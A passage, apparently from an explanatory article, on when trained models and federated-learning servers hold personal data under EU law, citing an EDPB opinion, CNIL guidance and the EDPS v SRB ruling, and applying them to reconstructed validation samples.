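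Under the opinion, the risk that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, including by probabilistic means, must be insignificant. The risk that someone could obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not, must also be insignificant. The assessment covers all the means that the model's operator or another person is reasonably likely to use. The Board lists tests against membership inference, model inversion and reconstruction, among other attacks, as relevant evidence.

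By this standard, a few unrecognisable images would be poor evidence of anonymity. A federated server also has the weights, the training history and usually the individual updates, so it has many more ways to extract data than someone who can only query the finished model.

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, followed in July 2025 with guidance on analysing a model's status, which also relies on re-identification tests. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that whether pseudonymised data are personal data for a recipient depends on whether that recipient has reasonable means of identifying the people concerned. This reasoning suggests that reconstructed samples could be personal data for the server, which can link them to clients, but not for an outsider who cannot.

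Neither the opinion nor the ruling deals specifically with validation samples. If a sample relates to an identifiable patient, creating and storing it would be a further use of personal data, and the server's operator would need a legal basis for it. Photographs of machine parts would not normally be personal data, but they might reveal a manufacturer's trade secrets.
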